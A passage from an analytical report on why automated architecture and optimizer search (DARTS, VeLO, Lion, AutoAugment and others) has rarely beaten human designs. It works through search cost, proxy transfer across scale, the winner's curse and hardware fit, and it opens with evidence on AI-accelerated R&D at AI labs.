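METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this is roughly the current situation there. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought AI probably explained most of the difference. But according to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic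 redacted most of the evidence it relied on.

The most direct evidence about design comes from interviews in OpenAI's November post, as reported by The Rundown AI. Staff said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and they complained about the agents' research judgment. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights could concern the architecture, the optimizer or only the training data.

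## Search cost, transfer and benchmark overfitting compared across the cases

No single explanation fits all ten cases. The compute needed for search was a serious obstacle in the early years, but several methods came to need little and still were not widely adopted. Poor transfer across scale fits the failures better, though developers have also adopted designs whose lead shrank in larger models. Benchmark overfitting inflated many published gains, in human design as well as in automated search.

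The three problems are also connected. Full-scale tests take too much compute, so researchers use small proxies. These are quick enough that researchers test thousands of candidates on them, but the results are noisy, so they may pick one that scored well by chance.

| Case | Outcome | Search cost | Transfer across scale | Benchmark overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell search | Absent from leading language models | Thousands of GPU-days at first, about four with DARTS | Good from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet | Gains often within seed noise |
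| Phone networks | Adopted | Affordable, and one search can serve many devices | Hardly needed, as candidates were close to full size | Little sign |
| AutoAugment | Random methods replaced it | High, later a thousandth of that | Poor, as the small proxy favoured mild changes | Little sign |
| Transformer searches | Squared ReLU and some layer arrangements adopted | One large run could repay Primer's search | Mixed | Evolved Transformer failed in another codebase |
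| Swish and Lion | Swish adopted, Lion rarely used | Moderate | Lion's lead faded on language models | Lion's search overfitted its proxy |
| Shampoo, SOAP and Muon (human-designed) | Muon adopted | Mostly tuning | Lead shrank but did not vanish | Weak baselines inflated early claims |
| Learned optimizers | Not adopted | Enormous for VeLO, a few GPU-hours for Celo2 | Poor | Celo could overfit its four tasks |
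| Research community | Source of most current designs | Very high, but shared | Mixed, with tests in stages | Most published changes fail on retesting |
| Evolution with language models | Kernels adopted, layers not | Moderate | Not needed for kernels, uncertain for layers | Likely in ASI-Arch |
| Research agents | Used mainly for tuning | Low | Good from 12 to 24 layers in autoresearch | Repeated runs kept it in check |

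### The cost of 1,000 candidates

Suppose that one full training run takes one unit of compute. Testing 1,000 candidates at full scale then takes 1,000 units. If the winning design saves 10% of each later run, the developer needs 10,000 such runs to recover the compute. In general, the number of runs needed is

$$n = \frac{N f}{s}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $f$ is the fraction of a full run that each one gets, and $s$ is the fraction of compute that the winner saves.

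At one-thousandth scale, the same 1,000 tests take only one unit of compute. A design that saves 10% recovers that after ten runs, and one that halves the compute recovers it after two. The proxy is still fairly large, because compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, each falls by a factor of only about 32. For a model with 30 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens, the proxy would have about 950 million weights and 19 billion tokens.

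Full-scale search is therefore infeasible for large models, but any developer who trains several of them can afford to search on proxies. Human designers also need compute to test their ideas, and automating the proposals doesn't remove that need. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With ten times the labour and no extra compute, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast.

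Compute requirements alone cannot explain why neural architecture search and learned optimizers failed to take over. DARTS reduced the compute for a cell search about 500-fold from NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days. VeLO's meta-training took roughly 2.9 million TPU-hours, while Celo2's took 4.5 GPU-hours. If compute had been the main obstacle, DARTS and Celo2 should have spread quickly.

DARTS and Celo2 didn't spread because their results gave developers little reason to switch. DARTS cells were barely better than the best random ones, and Celo2 performed about as well as Muon when both used the same orthogonalization. Saving compute also made the tests less realistic, because DARTS evaluated operations inside a shared network and Celo2 was trained on 8-by-8-pixel images. The need for so much compute probably did the most harm indirectly, by leading researchers to use proxies that were too far from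 the intended use.

### How a small proxy picks the wrong design

The loss of a language model usually falls with compute along a curve that gradually flattens towards a floor. Take two invented designs, P and Q, with losses

$$L_P = 1.8 + 1.50\,c^{-0.08} \qquad\qquad L_Q = 1.8 + 1.60\,c^{-0.10}$$

where $c$ is compute as a multiple of the proxy run. P starts lower, but Q improves faster.

| Compute | Loss of P | Loss of Q | Better design |
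|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proxy) | 3.300 | 3.400 | P |
| 10 | 3.048 | 3.071 | P |
| 25 | 2.959 | 2.960 | About equal |
| 100 | 2.838 | 2.810 | Q |
| 1,000 (full run) | 2.663 | 2.602 | Q |

A search on the proxy selects P by a clear margin. At full scale, Q would reach P's final loss with about 480 units of compute instead of 1,000, so choosing P roughly doubles the compute needed. Repeating the proxy test wouldn't correct the choice, because P does perform better at that size.

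Testing in stages helps only partly. A developer could test 1,000 designs at a thousandth of full compute, the best 50 at a hundredth, and the best five at a tenth. The stages would use the compute of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 full runs, for a total of two. This catches designs that do well at small scale but lose their advantage at larger scale, which was the problem in Lion's search. But it would eliminate Q after the first stage if 50 other designs did better there.

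### Evidence that rankings change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues looked for such crossings in real models. They trained more than 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same text. The table gives log-perplexity (lower is better) for four of the families. The GLU-Transformer has gated feed-forward layers, and Performer uses a form of linear attention. The sizes listed are those of the standard Transformer, and a dash marks a missing result.

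| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | GLU-Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| 223 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| 738 million | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by search, was slightly ahead of the standard Transformer at the smallest size and behind at every other. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it led at the two smallest sizes but trailed by 3.5 points at the third. The largest Evolved Transformer had fewer weights than its standard counterpart but needed 12% more arithmetic, so the comparison at that size is not exact. Across all sizes, the fitted slope of improvement with compute was 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.54 for the standard one, which had the steepest slope of the ten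 families.

The human-designed variants also did relatively worse at larger sizes. The gated layer's lead shrank from 0.12 to nothing, and Performer fell further behind. Tay and colleagues trained every family with the same optimizer, schedule and number of steps, which probably favoured the standard Transformer, since people had developed those settings for it. Even so, the study shows that a result at one size is weak evidence about another, whether a person or a search designed the model. Developers later adopted gated layers widely, so a shrinking lead does not rule out adoption.

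Other innovations help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with the LSTMs they replaced in language modelling. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 training runs gives a gap of about 77-fold. A test on very small models would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage.

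Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important design may look modest, or even harmful, until someone tries it at scale. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some advances with large benefits at scale did little in small tests or made results worse. A search that keeps only the designs that do best on a small proxy would discard these advances.

But the benefit of most changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not depend on scale. When they removed the newer activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule from a modern Transformer, it still improved with compute at almost the same rate. Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent also stayed about constant. For components like these, tests on a small proxy should usually identify the better option. However, the largest Transformer in the experiment had only 29 million weights, and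 in the Stanford comparison of optimizers, Muon's lead shrank as models grew from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that successful algorithms work better at large scale partly because researchers developed them while scaling up compute. On this reading, people found designs that suit large models partly because they were looking for them. An automated search that rewards only small-model results does not select for such designs.

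Poor transfer is a good explanation for why learned optimizers and the Evolved Transformer did not displace human designs, and it also explains why AutoAugment's policies were too mild. It explains less about cell search, because NASNet's cells, which were found on CIFAR-10, worked well on ImageNet, and searched cells had only a small advantage over random ones even on CIFAR-10.

### The winner's curse

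A search can also choose badly without any change of scale. Suppose that $N$ candidates are equally good, with true accuracy $\mu$, and that random differences between training runs add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The measured accuracy of candidate $i$ is

$$x_i = \mu + \sigma z_i$$

where the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The search reports the largest $x_i$, so the winner's apparent lead is $\sigma$ times the largest $z_i$.

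The chance that one draw exceeds a positive value $z$ is less than $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $N$ candidates, the expected number above $z$ is therefore less than $N e^{-z^2/2}$. This limit falls to one when $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the best draw should be somewhere near that value:

$$\text{apparent lead} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The formula slightly overestimates the lead. For 1,000 candidates it gives $3.7\sigma$, while the exact average is about $3.2\sigma$. The lead also grows slowly with the number of candidates, and even for a million the formula gives only $5.3\sigma$.

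For cells in the DARTS space, Wan and colleagues cite noise of about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy among the better architectures. If a search fully trained 1,000 cells, each with a true accuracy of 97.0%, the best would score about 97.3% on average. That 0.3-point gain would be due entirely to luck, yet it is more than four times the difference between DARTS and the best random search.

Retraining the selected architecture with a new random seed removes this bias on average, and DARTS and ENAS both retrain their chosen cells. The bias returns if researchers repeat the search or the retraining several times and report only the best result.

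Real candidates are not all equally good, which makes the problem smaller. If true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and both they and the noise follow bell curves, the share of the winner's measured lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The architectures used to build NAS-Bench-301 had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so with noise of 0.1 points, about 98% of the top architecture's measured lead would be real. However, that spread includes many poor cells, and among good cells whose true scores differ by only 0.1 points, half the lead would be due to noise. Short training or shared weights can add much more noise, as the unstable rankings in weight-sharing experiments suggest.

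In ASI-Arch's final results, the five large models averaged 0.56 points above DeltaNet, and the best was 0.97 above. If five designs are equally good and noise in their scores has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best is expected to beat their average by $1.16\sigma$, so a $\sigma$ of only 0.35 points would explain the 0.41-point gap between the best design and the average. Noise would not by itself explain why the five designs did better than DeltaNet on average.

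Human researchers have the same problem because they mostly publish their successes. Overfitting therefore explains why published gains disappear on retesting, but not why human designs have done better than automated ones. Researchers' main protection is that other groups retest successful ideas on different models and data. An automated search can build in the same protection, as Prime Intellect did by requiring eight runs for each result.

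### Search spaces that already contain the gain

A simpler explanation for the cell searches is that people had already made most of the important design choices when they chose the search space. Wan and colleagues tested this by switching off the operations in 30 good architectures, starting with the least important. On average, they had to switch off six of the 16 operations before accuracy fell significantly. Of the seven types of operation available, only skip connections and two sizes of separable convolution mattered much, and people had invented all three.

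Researchers kept using the DARTS space, although better search strategies had little chance to show an advantage there. Wan and colleagues estimate that almost 80% of the papers proposing new search methods at three leading conferences in the preceding year used this space or close relatives for at least some of their main results, and about 60% used nothing else.

AutoAugment fits the same explanation, since random choice from its list of operations did as well as the searched policy. Swish fits too, because it was almost one of the functions its search started with. VeLO does not, since its update rule was very flexible and it still failed on large models. In Primer's more open space, most random programs did not train stably. Widening a narrow space gives the search more to discover, but most of the added candidates fail. Language models ease this problem but have so far mostly recombined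 published ideas.

### Whether the prize is too small

Perhaps no architecture or optimizer could offer enough improvement to justify a search. Estimates of overall algorithmic progress seem to argue against this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

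where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Llama models they estimated $k = 0.168$, and they found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

Estimates range from 1 to 50, depending mainly on which Llama family sets $k$. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, but the Transformer's history contradicts this. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an annual factor of 16 to 60 by tracking the models that reached each capability with the least compute.

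Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed a large part of the recent gains in AI capability to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. That figure does not separate better algorithms from more compute or better data.

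"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates can include better training data, reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, as well as better architectures and optimizers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate data from the rest. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

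A 3.7-fold gain over six years is about 24% a year, split among architecture, optimizer, schedule, starting weights and other settings. A search over one component can capture only part of that gain. The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the improvements they had tested, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. All these experiments were small-scale, and the gain from recipes may be larger in leading models.

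The small room for improvement therefore helps explain why dramatic successes are rare. It can't be the whole explanation, because Muon gained users with a token saving of perhaps 10% to 40%, plus practical benefits in memory and batch size. An automated method with the same benefits would presumably have gained users too.

### Hardware and software built for existing designs

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. Most components of deep learning existed decades before it succeeded, but ordinary processors were too slow at the matrix multiplications it needs. Graphics chips, originally built for images and games, did them well. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two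 processor cores and four graphics chips.

Current AI chips could hold back new ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary image networks. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on general processors but very slowly on AI accelerators. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips optimized for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which may need different hardware.

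Several automated designs ran into this problem, including NASNet-A on phones, the ASI-Arch layers, and learned optimizers in PyTorch. AutoAugment and Lion needed no special hardware, but they didn't become standard either. Muon spread even though it needed new distributed software. Its core operation is a series of matrix multiplications, which current chips do best.

Poor fit with hardware handicaps new layers, but a search can account for it by measuring speed on the target chip. The searches for MnasNet and LFM2 both did this, and the resulting models reached users.

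### What separated the adopted methods from DARTS and VeLO

The phone searches, Swish and Muon succeeded for somewhat different reasons, which the table compares with DARTS and VeLO.

| Method | How close tests came to final use | Whether people could change the result | Advantage over a good alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches | Very close, with latency measured on real chips | Yes, and they improved it by hand | Faster at similar accuracy |
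| Swish | Easy to test in any model | Yes, it is a short formula | Small or none inside a gated layer |
| Muon | Tests in stages, up to a trillion weights | Yes, they added weight decay and QK-Clip | Modest saving in tokens, larger batches, less memory |
| DARTS | Distant, with shared weights and small images | Yes, but most changes made little difference | About 0.07 points over random search |
| VeLO | Distant, with few tasks above 25 million weights | Hardly, as the rule was a trained network | Large on small tasks, none on the largest models |

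The architecture searches for phones avoided most of the transfer problem because they could test models close to the final product. Even so, EfficientNet, which came from a search, lost its lead over a more manual design when people enlarged it well beyond the size used in the search. Muon had to work at several model sizes in turn, and people could find and fix problems at each stage.

Swish is an exception, because it spread as part of SwiGLU without a clear advantage of its own. Lion was just as readable and easy to test, but that wasn't enough to make developers keep it. It wasn't part of a comparable design, so its lack of a reliable gain on language models hurt its adoption.

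DARTS's main weakness was that it produced no gain worth keeping. VeLO had large gains on small tasks. But it combined the update rule, step size and schedule in one trained system, so when it failed on a large model, developers could not keep the part that worked and replace the rest. Celo2 separated these parts again and handled much larger models than Celo could.
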